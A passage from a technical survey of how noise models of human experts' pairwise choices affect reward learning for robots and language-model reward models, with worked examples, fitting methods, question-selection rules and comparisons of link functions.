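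Learning speed depended mainly on the expert's actual reliability. A robot that badly underrated a good expert (ME = 0.25, MA = 1) learned faster than one that correctly judged a mediocre expert (ME = MA = 0.5). The assumed reliability mattered less, but it caused the extra mistakes that surprised Akrour and colleagues. With the same expert (ME = 0.25), the robot that assumed MA = 1 learned more slowly than the one that assumed MA = 0.25 and asked harder questions, so the expert made more mistakes.

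The noise model itself explains the slower learning. Suppose an answer agrees with one weight vector by a margin of 0.1 and contradicts another by 0.1. The answer multiplies the odds of the first vector by 7.6 with MA = 0.25, but by only 2.0 with MA = 1. The pessimistic robot therefore needs about three answers to learn as much as the other learns from one.

The rewards in the grid show why its questions are harder. If the weights have unit length and the time shares add up to one, as in the e-puck trial, the centre and the corner farthest from the goal differ by only 0.04. Even the best expert, with ME = 0.25, would rank them correctly 74% of the time, and the worst 59%. The goal and the centre differ by 0.70, so the best expert would always rank them correctly and the worst would do so 98% of the time. A robot that improves quickly therefore soon gives the expert clearer differences to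 judge.

Akrour and colleagues write that underrating the expert led to more mistakes whatever the expert's true competence. Their plot of error rates supports this only for the best expert, because it shows no other expert with two values of MA. The effect also depends on the task. When the robot had to balance a pole on a cart, two comparisons were enough on average for every combination of ME and MA.

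The experiment made the robot's task easier in two other ways. The simulated expert followed the robot's own noise model, so only the value of one parameter could be wrong. And because MA was never smaller than ME, the robot never overestimated an expert's reliability. The results therefore show only the harm from underestimating it.

### When the program overrates the expert

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines both kinds of error. Its scale parameter is a rationality coefficient, which, unlike s, is higher for a more reliable person. In simulations and a study with human users, overestimating rationality could have "dire effects" on the accuracy of the learned reward and on regret, the reward lost by acting on a wrong estimate. Fitting the coefficient to real answers led to better learned rewards than assuming a default value, even when people's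 errors were systematic rather than random.

Suppose the expert's true scale is s and the program assumes s/2. Two reward functions rank each pair in a series in opposite orders, both by a margin of s. By chance, the expert gives two more answers that agree with the wrong function than with the right one. The correct odds in favour of the wrong function are 28 to 1, but the program calculates about 1,850 to 1. It may then stop asking about these pairs, or give the robot a behaviour that is best only under the wrong function.

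This danger exists only if something fixes the size of the rewards. A program that maximizes the likelihood without a prior or a limit on the weights can use any value of s, because the fitted rewards grow or shrink to compensate. Overestimating the expert's reliability causes harm when the weights have unit length, when there is an informative prior, or when the program combines several kinds of feedback.

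The 2022 study recommends a separate coefficient for each kind of feedback, for the last of these reasons. It also found that the coefficient affects which kind is worth collecting. When people acted very suboptimally, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, in which the person performs the task, even with the same coefficient for both.

A designer who has to guess the expert's reliability is probably better off assuming the expert is somewhat unreliable. In the grid world, that assumption required extra questions, while the 2022 study found that overrating the expert can lead to the wrong reward. This advice is reasonable but untested, because no experiment here compares the two errors on the same task with the same number of answers.

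### A scale for each expert

When several experts judge the same options and share a reward function, their comparisons determine the ratio of their scales, though not the absolute scales. Suppose Ana ranks a pair correctly 84% of the time and Ben 69%. The margin then equals Ana's s and half of Ben's, so Ben's scale is twice Ana's.

The ratio determines how much weight each expert's answers should get. On close comparisons, the information in an answer is proportional to 1/s², so it takes four answers from Ben to replace one from Ana. A program that gives both experts the same scale loses some of the information in Ana's answers.

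Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, extends the logistic model by estimating each worker's accuracy along with the rewards. It treats disagreement as random error. In *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, Simpson and Gurevych instead give every worker the same noise scale but a personal reward function, made up of a shared consensus and the worker's own deviation from it.

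One study compared three models on crowdsourced judgements about which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing. The data covered 1,442 workers, 1,052 arguments and about 16,400 training pairs. On arguments from a topic and stance that the models had not seen, Crowd-BT predicted the consensus with 75% accuracy, a model with a single reward function and one noise scale for everybody reached 77%, and a model with personal reward functions reached 79%.

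Reliability may still vary between workers. Crowd-BT cannot score arguments it hasn't seen, so Simpson and Gurevych passed its results to a second program that predicted scores from the text, and this step may have lost some accuracy. There were also only about 11 training pairs per worker. In the calibration exercise, even 20 answers with a known margin gave only a rough estimate of one person's σ. With so few answers, each worker's scale needs a prior that keeps it close to the crowd's average, or a few workers will look infallible by luck. Fitting individual scales can also make workers with sincere but unusual tastes look careless.

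### A scale for each option

Noise can also belong to the options. Nearly everyone may find one chatbot answer decent, while another delights some people and annoys others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a Gaussian model in which each response has its own mean reward r and standard deviation σ. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

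Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

If the two standard deviations are equal, this is the ordinary probit model with s = √2·σ. The logistic model can represent a split vote only by moving the two rewards closer together, while the new model can also leave the means far apart and raise σ.

Comparisons alone cannot distinguish a small margin with little noise from a larger margin with more noise. A 57% win rate fits a margin of 0.19 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a margin of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 2.7. Fang and colleagues prove that the familiar ambiguities remain, since adding a constant to every reward r, or multiplying every r and standard deviation σ by the same factor, doesn't affect the choices. The problem is worse in language-model data because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own constant and multiplier without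 changing any predicted choice.

Their solution is to add two coarse labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. One records whether the response clears a low bar and the other whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at τ₁ and τ₂, the chance of clearing bar k is

qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ)/σ)

That gives two equations for two unknowns. Writing aₖ for Φ⁻¹(qₖ), the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the bar, the solution is

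σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(a₁ − a₂) and r = τ₁ + σ·a₁

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. Response A clears the low bar 97.7% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, so a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0, which gives σ = 1 and r = 1. Response B clears the low bar 84.1% of the time and the high bar 57.9% of the time, so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.2, which gives σ = 2.5 and r = 1.5. B has the higher mean and would win 57% of comparisons with A, but it is much more likely to fall below the low bar. The positions of the bars now fix the unit of reward, as the unit-length weights did for the e-puck.

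A single bar would give only one equation for two unknowns, r and σ. Fang and colleagues prove that with two bars, the estimates of both approach the true values as the data grow, at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets. In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, the anchored model recovered the true values of both, while the model without anchors did not.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama models on comparisons that each had several votes. They had no human anchors, so they scored every response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models. They set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. The table shows how often the resulting models picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are the training datasets, and 1B, 3B and 8B are model sizes in billions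 of parameters.

| Model | MultiPref, 1B | MultiPref, 3B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, trained on vote shares | 44.7% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| Logistic, trained on majority votes | 58.6% | 75.9% | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Separate σ, no anchors | 48.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Separate σ, Skywork anchors | 67.0% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Separate σ, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 58.6% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

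The anchors helped a lot on MultiPref but hardly at all on HelpSteer2 with the largest model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, they improved the 8B models trained on MultiPref by less than one percentage point.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from a better noise model, because no logistic model was trained with the same anchors. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so its anchors pass on some of the knowledge of a stronger reward model. Copying the anchor model can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the 8B model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 83.1% on MultiPref, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself (81.7%).

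The machine-made anchors also don't fit the theory's assumption that anchors and votes reflect the same spread of opinion, because a single judge that scores each response once produces no spread. The fitted σ may therefore partly measure how hard the judge's score is to predict from the text, rather than how much people disagree.

The estimates of σ were still useful. Fang and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and used the reward model to choose the best, by either the mean or a quantile of each response's reward distribution. Choosing by a low quantile, which penalizes a large σ, gave better responses according to a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b. In the example above, the tenth percentile is −0.3 for A and −1.7 for B, so choosing by the tenth percentile would select A, although B wins more comparisons.

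## Fitting the models

Once a designer has chosen a noise model and a scale, a program has to turn the expert's answers into a reward function. If there are only a few candidate reward functions, the program can score each one exactly by multiplying probabilities.

### Three candidates and three answers

Suppose the reward for a robot arm's movement depends on two features, speed and smoothness, and that three candidate weight vectors have equal prior probability. A = (1, 0) puts weight only on speed, B = (0.6, 0.8) puts weight on both features, and C = (0, 1) puts weight only on smoothness.

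The expert gives three answers. Each enters the calculation as a feature difference, the preferred movement's features minus the rejected one's. The differences are (0.6, −0.2), (−0.2, 0.6) and (−0.5, −0.1). In the third comparison, the expert preferred a movement that was both slower and jerkier, which contradicts all three candidates.

The margin is the weighted sum of the differences. For B and the first answer, it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.2.

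| Answer | Margin under A | Margin under B | Margin under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.38 | −0.1 |

The noise model turns each margin into a probability, and the product of the three probabilities in a column is that candidate's likelihood. Under the probit model with s = 0.4, B's likelihood is Φ(0.5) × Φ(0.9) × Φ(−0.95) = 0.691 × 0.816 × 0.171, or 0.097. The likelihoods of A and C are 0.030 and 0.116. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the posterior. The other models work the same way.

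| Noise model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, s = 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Clipped linear, δ = 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Averaged clipped linear, M = 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

After two answers, B leads under every model because it is the only candidate that agrees with both. The third answer counts least against C, because it contradicts C by only 0.1. C then overtakes B under two of the three models, but B stays narrowly ahead under the averaged model.

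The clipped linear result depends heavily on the cut-off δ. B's worst margin, −0.38, is just inside it, so that comparison multiplies B's likelihood by 0.025 rather than zero. If δ were 0.38, B's likelihood would be zero and C's posterior probability would be 1. If δ were 0.2, all three candidates would have zero likelihood, and the posterior would be undefined.

These scales are illustrative and don't match one another, so the results differ partly because the models assume different amounts of noise. The shapes of the curves matter too. With M = 1.38, which brings the averaged curve close to this probit curve, B still leads C by 0.45 to 0.40. A logistic curve matched to the probit gives 0.13, 0.41 and 0.47, almost the same as the probit.

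Listing every candidate reward function soon becomes impossible as the number of weights grows. A grid with ten values for each of the e-puck's 16 weights would contain 10¹⁶ candidates. Practical methods either search for one good reward function or approximate the posterior.

### Maximum likelihood by gradient descent

Maximum likelihood needs only the answers and a noise model, with no prior. The program starts from some weights and repeatedly changes them to reduce the total loss, the sum of −log F(z). It returns a single reward function, with no indication of how uncertain that function is.

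When the reward is linear, each answer pushes the weights in the direction of its feature difference x:

push = (F′(z)/F(z))·x

The ratio F′/F sets the strength of the push. At candidate B in the example, the three answers push with strengths of 1.3, 0.8 and 3.7 under the probit model. The mistaken answer pushes hardest because it fits worst.

For a neural network, the ratio is the same, with the gradient of the margin in place of x. Each step can use a small random batch of answers, so the computation per step does not depend on the size of the dataset, which makes the method practical for networks with billions of weights. The method works best with the Gaussian and logistic models, because both are smooth and log-concave and never give an answer zero probability.

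In the clipped linear model, the strength of the push is 1/(δ + z) when z is between −δ and δ. For the third answer at B, it is 50. Above δ, the push is zero, which is harmless because the answer already fits. Below −δ, both F and F′ are zero, so the loss is infinite and the ratio is 0/0. Programmers often avoid log 0 by replacing zero with a tiny positive number, but then the loss is flat in that region, so an answer that badly contradicts the current weights doesn't push them.

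Allowing for random answers solves only half of this problem. With ε = 0.1, no answer is impossible, so A's posterior probability in the example rises from 0 to 0.08. But the curve is still flat below −δ, so the third answer would contribute nothing to the gradient for a program that started at A.

The averaged model has the same flat regions beyond M. Its infinite slope at zero also causes problems for the many programs that start with all rewards equal. Random starting weights avoid this but may lead to different peaks of the likelihood.

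### Gaussian approximations to the posterior

A second family of methods adds a prior and produces a Gaussian belief about the rewards, with a mean and a covariance. The program can then report how uncertain its reward estimates are and, under the probit model, predict new choices with the averaging formula.

The simplest is the Laplace approximation, the Gaussian centred on the most probable rewards that Chu and Ghahramani used. Its width depends on how sharply the posterior bends at that peak. *POLAR*, the robotics toolbox, computes the covariance as

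Σ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹

where Σ₀ is the prior covariance and Λ contains the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the peak. Sharp bending means small variances.

Expectation propagation replaces the factor F(z) for each answer with a Gaussian factor, then improves these one at a time. It removes one answer's Gaussian factor, puts the true factor back, computes the mean and variance of the result, and picks the new Gaussian factor that reproduces them. It cycles through the answers until the factors stop changing much. Variational methods instead search all Gaussians for the one closest to the posterior. Their usual measure of closeness heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none, so the chosen Gaussian tends to be narrower than the posterior.

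The choice of noise model can substantially change what we infer from a single answer. For example, if the prior for a margin is a standard Gaussian and the expert chooses the first option, the probability that this option is actually the worse one depends on the noise model.

| Method | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 25% | 3% |
| Expectation propagation | 25% | 10% |
| Laplace | 27% | 27% |

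The exact posterior, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation nearly agree when the expert is noisy. With a reliable expert, the exact posterior is a bell curve with its left half almost cut away. Its peak is near the cut, at 0.24, but its mean is 0.79. The Laplace approximation centres its Gaussian on the peak, so much of it lies on the wrong side of the cut. Expectation propagation gets the mean and variance right but can't reproduce the cut.

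According to Takeno and colleagues (2023), cited by Benavoli and Azzimonti, for the probit model sampling is more accurate than the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation or variational methods.

The Laplace approximation works equally well with the logistic model, but poorly with the clipped models. An answer past the cut-off δ adds nothing to Λ, so it doesn't narrow the approximate belief. Under the averaged model, small mistakes can make Λ negative, and the formula may then give a negative variance. Expectation propagation works better because it needs only means and variances. The probit and clipped linear models have formulas for these, and the others need only a one-dimensional numerical integral.

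With Gaussian processes, both the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation are slow for a large pool of options, because computing time grows with the cube of the pool's size. Memory grows with the square, so for 10,000 options the covariance matrix alone has 100 million entries. *POLAR* keeps the problem manageable by estimating rewards for only a subset of the possible robot settings.

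*Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* uses stochastic variational inference instead. It represents the full set of items with a smaller set, called inducing points, and updates the approximation at each step from a random sample of the answers. The time and memory needed per step therefore don't grow with the dataset. Over many steps the program still uses all the answers, whereas an earlier method by Khan and colleagues saved time by learning from a subsample.

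### Exact sampling for the probit model

With a probit model and a Gaussian prior, a program can sample directly from the skew Gaussian posterior instead of using a Gaussian approximation. This produces many plausible reward functions.

Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a method that uses the hidden errors behind the answers. Each answer means that a margin plus a Gaussian error was positive. The program first draws these noisy margins, one per answer, from a Gaussian restricted to positive values. It then draws the rewards given the noisy margins. This second step is routine because the rewards now have an ordinary Gaussian distribution, as if the expert had reported each margin as a number with some measurement error.

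Only the restricted Gaussian is difficult. The program samples it with a method called linear elliptical slice sampling:

1. Start from a point that satisfies all the restrictions.
2. Draw a new point from the unrestricted Gaussian.
3. Trace the ellipse that passes through both points and is centred on zero.
4. Calculate which parts of the ellipse satisfy the restrictions, and choose a random point there.

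Every round produces a valid point, so the program never has to discard one. Benavoli and Azzimonti drew 60,000 samples this way for Alice's temperature preferences without noise.

The restricted Gaussian has one dimension for each answer, so asking more questions about the same 16 temperatures slows this method, while the matrices for Laplace stay the same size. Benavoli and Azzimonti still use Laplace to set the kernel's parameters, because the exact calculation would require a difficult high-dimensional integral.

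### Particles on a sphere

Fitting the averaged clipped linear model requires a method that works without gradients or log-concavity. In 2013, Akrour and colleagues used importance sampling, which represents the posterior by a large number of candidate weight vectors, or particles. The calculation is the same as in the three-candidate example, but with thousands of random candidates.

1. The program draws n particles uniformly from the unit sphere and gives each the same importance, 1/n.
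2. After each answer, it multiplies every particle's importance by the probability which that particle gives to the answer, then rescales the importances to add up to one.
3. It calculates the effective number of particles, 1/Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the importance of particle i.
4. If this number falls below n/r, where r is a preset number greater than 1, it replaces the particles with a new set drawn from the current posterior.

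The effective number is n when all n particles are equally important and 1 when a single particle has all the importance. For the three candidates, it is 2.5 under the probit model, 2.4 under the averaged model and 1.4 under the clipped linear model. When the effective number is low, the program spends most of its time on particles of little importance.

To draw new particles, Akrour and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. The walk starts from the most important particle. At each step it chooses a random distance, picks a random point within that distance of the current one, and scales the new point to length one. If the new weights have a higher likelihood, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the current one. A proposal from one point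 to another is as likely as the reverse, so this ratio needs no correction.

The grid world experiment used 10,000 particles and replaced them when the effective number fell below 2,000. For each replacement, the program ran a walk of five million steps and kept 10,000 points from it. Only later answers changed the weights of the new particles, so the earlier answers weren't counted twice.

For the e-puck, 50,000 particles were enough without any replacement, because the robot learned from so few answers. They still cover a sphere in 16 dimensions so thinly that even the nearest particle typically points more than 30 degrees away from the true weights. The robot could succeed anyway because many other weight vectors also lead to the right behaviour.

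Importance sampling works with any noise model whose choice probabilities a program can compute, but zero likelihoods still cause problems. Neither reweighting nor the random walk can restore weights that gave an answer zero probability. If every particle's importance reaches zero, the program can't rescale the importances and has no starting point for a walk. Using more particles (a larger M) makes this less likely, as does a noise model that assumes some answers are random.

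The number of weights is the bigger limit. As that number grows, random particles almost always miss the region that fits the experts' answers, and random walks need more steps to explore that region.

### Uncertainty in neural reward models

Recent methods for neural networks reduce the problem by tracking uncertainty in only part of the network, or by training several versions of it.

An ensemble is the most common choice. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, includes an ensemble of small networks trained on the same language model's representation of a text. The average of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. The method calculates the highest plausible chance that one response beats another from the top of the first response's reward range and the bottom of the second's.

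That calculation treats the two rewards as if they could err in opposite directions, which may exaggerate the uncertainty about the margin. Adding a constant to all of one network's scores would create apparent uncertainty without changing any predicted choice. The training loss limits this by penalising pairs whose two rewards don't sum to zero. *RewardUQ* found that model size and starting weights affected performance most across the methods it compared. Starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards would have helped much of the earlier work.

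Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer only. They first train the network as usual with the logistic loss, then calculate the curvature of the loss in the last layer's roughly 512 weights. The reward is linear in these weights, so the loss is convex in them. The curvature matrix has about 260,000 entries, few enough to compute exactly. The method ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers, so the model may be overconfident about texts for which those layers have learned poor features.

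One test compared this neural method with a Gaussian process on a standard mathematical function, using comparisons of the function's values instead of human choices. In two dimensions, the neural method ended with 44% less error on average over five runs. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 questions, while the neural method completed all 4,000. The runs had a ten-hour limit, so the results partly reflect computing speed.

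*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the features and the last-layer weights as random and averages the logistic choice probability over them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a variational method to infer a posterior over rewards from a few examples supplied when the model is in use.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates a neural reward model after every answer without retraining it. The method lets the network's weights vary in only 200 directions, found from the path of an initial training run. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, this reduces the covariance matrix from more than 16 million entries to 40,000.

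The update uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Let y be 1 if the expert chose the first option and 0 otherwise, p the predicted probability of that choice, and g the gradient of p in the 200 directions. With current mean μ and covariance Σ, the update is

K = Σg/(gᵀΣg + V)

new μ = μ + K·(y − p)

new Σ = Σ − K·gᵀΣ

A surprising answer makes y − p large and moves the mean further. V is a preset noise variance, so the designer has to choose two noise settings, V and the scale of the logistic curve. With a clipped linear curve, g would be zero beyond the cut-off, and even an answer to which the model gave zero probability would have no effect.

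On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the filter predicted held-out choices at least as well as ensembles, dropout, Laplace and last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo. It ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and over 40 times as fast as the Markov chain method, which needed more than a thousand steps after each answer. But the simulated annotators followed the same logistic model that the methods assumed. On real crowdsourced labels, none of the methods predicted choices very well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between annotators. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's language models.

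Better predictions didn't lead to clearly better behaviour either. Robots trained on the rewards from the different methods performed about equally well.

### Choosing the next question

A posterior also helps a program choose which comparisons to ask for. Wirth and colleagues note that an interactive system needs a rule for this, because it learns only about the comparisons it requests. The two main rules choose comparisons by the reward they lead to or by the information they provide, and the noise model affects the two rules differently.

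Before the expert answers any questions, the three candidates are equally likely. The program can ask about one of two pairs. In the wide pair, with feature difference (0.5, −0.5), one movement is much faster and the other much smoother. In the narrow pair, with difference (0.05, −0.05), the movements are almost the same. Candidate A favours the faster movement in both pairs, while B and C favour the smoother one.

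Information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the part of this uncertainty that would remain even if the program had the true weights.

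| Noise model | Gain from wide pair | Gain from narrow pair |
|---|---|---|
| None (step function) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probit, s = 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Clipped linear, δ = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.008 |
| Averaged clipped linear, M = 1 | 0.42 | 0.020 |

Without noise, the second term is zero and only the direction of each candidate's preference matters, so the two pairs look equally useful. Adding noise moves every candidate's prediction for the narrow pair close to 50%, and the gain from that pair almost disappears. The gain is about four times as large under the averaged model as under the probit, because the averaged model's curve is so steep near zero.

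As learning proceeds, a noiseless rule increasingly favours near-ties. The remaining candidates soon agree about the obvious pairs but still disagree about pairs that all of them rate almost equally, and the noiseless rule treats these as the most informative. A real expert can only guess at them. If the program also learns without a noise model, each guess eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, possibly including the true one. If it learns with a noise model but chooses questions without one, the answer barely changes the posterior, so the same near-tie can rank highest again and the program keeps asking about it.

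Some common rules for neural networks have this flaw. One is to ask about the options on which the members of an ensemble disagree most. If the program counts only their votes, a slight disagreement counts as much as a strong one. Cercola and colleagues point out that selecting questions by ensemble disagreement made performance worse on some tasks in the work of Christiano and colleagues. Zhou and Biyik compared information gain with disagreement and with plain entropy, which is only the first term of the formula. Information gain was the only one of the three with which all five of their methods did at least as well as with random questions.

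To estimate the gain, their program draws 100 reward functions from the posterior and compares the functions' predictions for each pair. The ensemble has only five reward functions to compare, but the filter also did best when every method used five.

Cercola and colleagues' program samples a reward function from the posterior and finds the best response under it. It then looks for a rival that is either strong or has a win probability with high variance. If every plausible reward function rates a pair as a tie, that variance is zero, so the variance criterion doesn't favor the pair either. In 38 runs on the two-dimensional test function, weighting both criteria equally required the fewest questions.

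Expected utility of selection, the rule that Akrour and colleagues use, is less vulnerable to near-ties because it is based on how much reward an answer is expected to add. In the example, the program's best guess before asking is the smoother movement. If the expert never erred, asking about the wide pair would improve the expected reward by 0.167, because there is a one-in-three chance that A is right, in which case the faster movement is better by 0.5. Asking about the narrow pair would improve it by 0.017. Probit noise reduces the improvement to 0.118 for the wide pair and to almost nothing for the narrow pair.

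Noise does not change the order of the pairs here, which helps explain why Akrour and colleagues could ignore it when choosing questions and still bound the loss by M/19.64. The expert compares each new behaviour with the best one so far, and so has to watch only one new demonstration per question.

Their robot then searches billions of policies for a good challenger. It draws a weight vector from the posterior, finds the best policy for it, and computes that policy's average trajectory. Next it averages the weight vectors under which this trajectory beats the current best, giving more important particles more influence, and finds the best policy for that average. Repeating these steps never lowers the noiseless score, but the search can stop at a local optimum, so the robot runs it from 50 different weight vectors and keeps the best result.

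## What comparisons between the models show

A designer can fit several noise models to the same answers. The designer then needs a metric to decide which model did best, and the usual metrics measure different things.

### Four yardsticks

The most direct measure is held-out likelihood, the average log probability that a model fitted to some of the answers gives to the rest. A second measure, calibration, is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all comparisons where a model gives one option an 80% chance, that option should win about 80% of the time.

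An expert with Gaussian noise who also answers 10% of questions at random would pick the better option 95% of the time when the margin is 3s. A Gaussian model that ignores the random answers predicts 99.9%, so it is badly calibrated at that margin. Its average loss per answer on these comparisons is 0.34, compared with 0.20 for a model that includes the random answers.

Accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which a model predicts the winner, would not show this difference. A link function is above 1/2 exactly when the margin is positive, so every link predicts the same winners for a given reward function. Two fitted models can differ in accuracy only if their reward functions differ, which may be due to the link, the scale, the starting weights or the length of training.

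A third measure is how well a model recovers the reward itself. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is mostly done in simulations. The measure should also ignore differences that do not affect behaviour. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) measures the distance between learned and true scores after multiplying the learned scores by a positive number and adding a constant for each prompt, both chosen to minimise that distance.

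The last way to compare noise models is by the behaviour they lead to. Researchers train a robot or language model on the learned reward, then score its behaviour with the true reward. Designers ultimately care about behaviour, but it's a crude measure of a noise model. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues say it is generally unclear how the loss on the answers relates to the quality of the policy, because the policy also depends on how the environment responds to the robot's actions. A reward function can be badly wrong about states the robot never visits without making its behaviour worse. If two routes are nearly tied, a tiny error can make the robot take the worse one, though that route is only slightly worse.

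### How many answers it takes to separate two links

Held-out likelihood can distinguish the Gaussian link from the logistic, but only slowly. If the expert picks the better option with probability p and the wrong model predicts q, that model's average disadvantage per answer is

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The unit is the nat, which measures log-likelihood using the natural logarithm. A lead of 3 nats corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. The table assumes that the margins are known and uses the usual slope of 1.702 for the logistic curve. Its last column shows how much information an answer provides about the margin under the Gaussian model, relative to an answer about two equally good options.

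| Margin | Nats per answer, Gaussian expert | Nats per answer, logistic expert | Answers for odds of 20 to 1 | Information about the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6s | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 13,000 | 88% |
| 2s | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 1,700 to 1,900 | 21% |
| 3s | 0.0027 | 0.0043 | 700 to 1,100 | 2% |
| 4s | 0.0010 | 0.0028 | 1,100 to 3,100 | 0.1% |

Easy questions therefore provide the most information about the noise but almost none about the reward. Liu and colleagues note that under the logistic model, comparisons with nearly certain outcomes add little information about the reward's weights. A program that chooses its questions to learn the reward quickly will avoid the comparisons that could test its noise model.

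When comparisons are close, the wrong link can score better even on a fairly large test set. For 1,000 held-out answers at a margin of 0.6s, the correct link should lead by 0.23 nats on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.68 nats, so the wrong link would lead more than a third of the time.

In 700 answers at 3s, a Gaussian expert would make about one mistake and a logistic expert about four. A few slips could easily account for that difference. If a Gaussian expert answers just 1% of questions at random, her error rate at 3s rises from 0.13% to 0.63%, almost the same as the logistic expert's 0.60%. Telling these two experts apart requires even easier questions, such as those at 5s, where the Gaussian expert with random answers still errs 0.5% of the time and the logistic expert only 0.02%.

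When the margins are unknown, a test has to use chains of comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C 84% of the time each, the two models' predictions for A against C differ by only about one percentage point. Even if both 84% figures were exact, it would take more than 1,000 answers about A and C to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one model over the other.

The averaged clipped linear model is easier to tell apart from the Gaussian. At a margin of half M, where the gap between the matched curves is near its largest, 250 to 300 answers are enough to distinguish them. That is still about ten times as many as a robot's teacher is likely to give.

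### When a wrong link does little harm

The links are hard to tell apart, but the choice between them may matter less when rewards are linear. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) shows that, under certain conditions, a program that fits the wrong link still finds the right direction for the weight vector and gets only its length wrong.

Let x be the feature difference in a comparison, w* the true weights and u = w*·x the true margin. The result needs three conditions:

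1. The expert's answer depends on x only through u.
2. The loss is convex in the margin, as the Gaussian and logistic losses are.
3. For any other weights w, the average of w·x over all comparisons with the same u is proportional to u.

The third is what Li and Duan call the linear conditional expectation condition. It holds if the feature differences are elliptically symmetric around zero, meaning that their density is constant on ellipsoids centred there. The Gaussian distribution is the best-known example.

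To prove this, we start with any weights w and group the comparisons by their true margin u. Within each group, we replace the margins w·x with their average. This can't increase the average loss, because the loss is convex and the answers within a group depend only on u. By the third condition, the new margins equal c·u for some constant c, which are the margins that the weights c·w* give. Some multiple of the true weights therefore fits at least as well as w.

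With enough data, then, using the wrong link function changes only c, and a robot that only maximizes reward behaves the same for any positive c. This holds even if the expert sometimes answers at random and the program assumes she never does.

The third condition is the most fragile. Suppose a designer asks about only two kinds of pair, one where the better option has one more unit of speed and one where it has one more unit of smoothness. The true weights are 1 for speed and 3 for smoothness, in units of s. The expert has Gaussian noise and answers 10% of questions at random, so she is right 80.7% of the time about speed and 94.9% about smoothness. A Gaussian model without random answers fits both figures perfectly, with weights of 0.87 and 1.63.

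The fitted reward makes smoothness 1.9 times as valuable as speed instead of three times, and more answers to the same questions won't correct this error. If the robot had to choose between 2.5 extra units of speed and one of smoothness, it would wrongly choose speed. The condition fails because the average speed difference isn't proportional to the true margin. It is 1 when the margin is 1 and 0 when the margin is 3.

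Fitting a logistic curve to purely Gaussian noise also gives a wrong estimate with these questions, in the opposite direction, making smoothness look 4.0 times as valuable as speed. The curves differ by less than 0.01, but the second pair is in the tail, where a small difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in margin.

Actual designs usually fall between these cases. Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, study a method that estimates the direction without specifying a link. They show that when elliptical symmetry fails, the error that remains with unlimited data is bounded, and that the bound is small if the symmetry nearly holds. For pairwise choices, their method averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected options, then corrects for correlations among the features. The bound also suggests an index of how far a design departs from symmetry, which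 a designer could check before trusting the result.

There is little reason to expect elliptical symmetry in robotics. The e-puck's features, for example, were shares of time that added up to one, and its program chose each new behaviour for comparison with the current best. The argument doesn't apply directly to a neural reward model, because the network learns its features from the same answers.

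### When a wrong model of the expert does more damage

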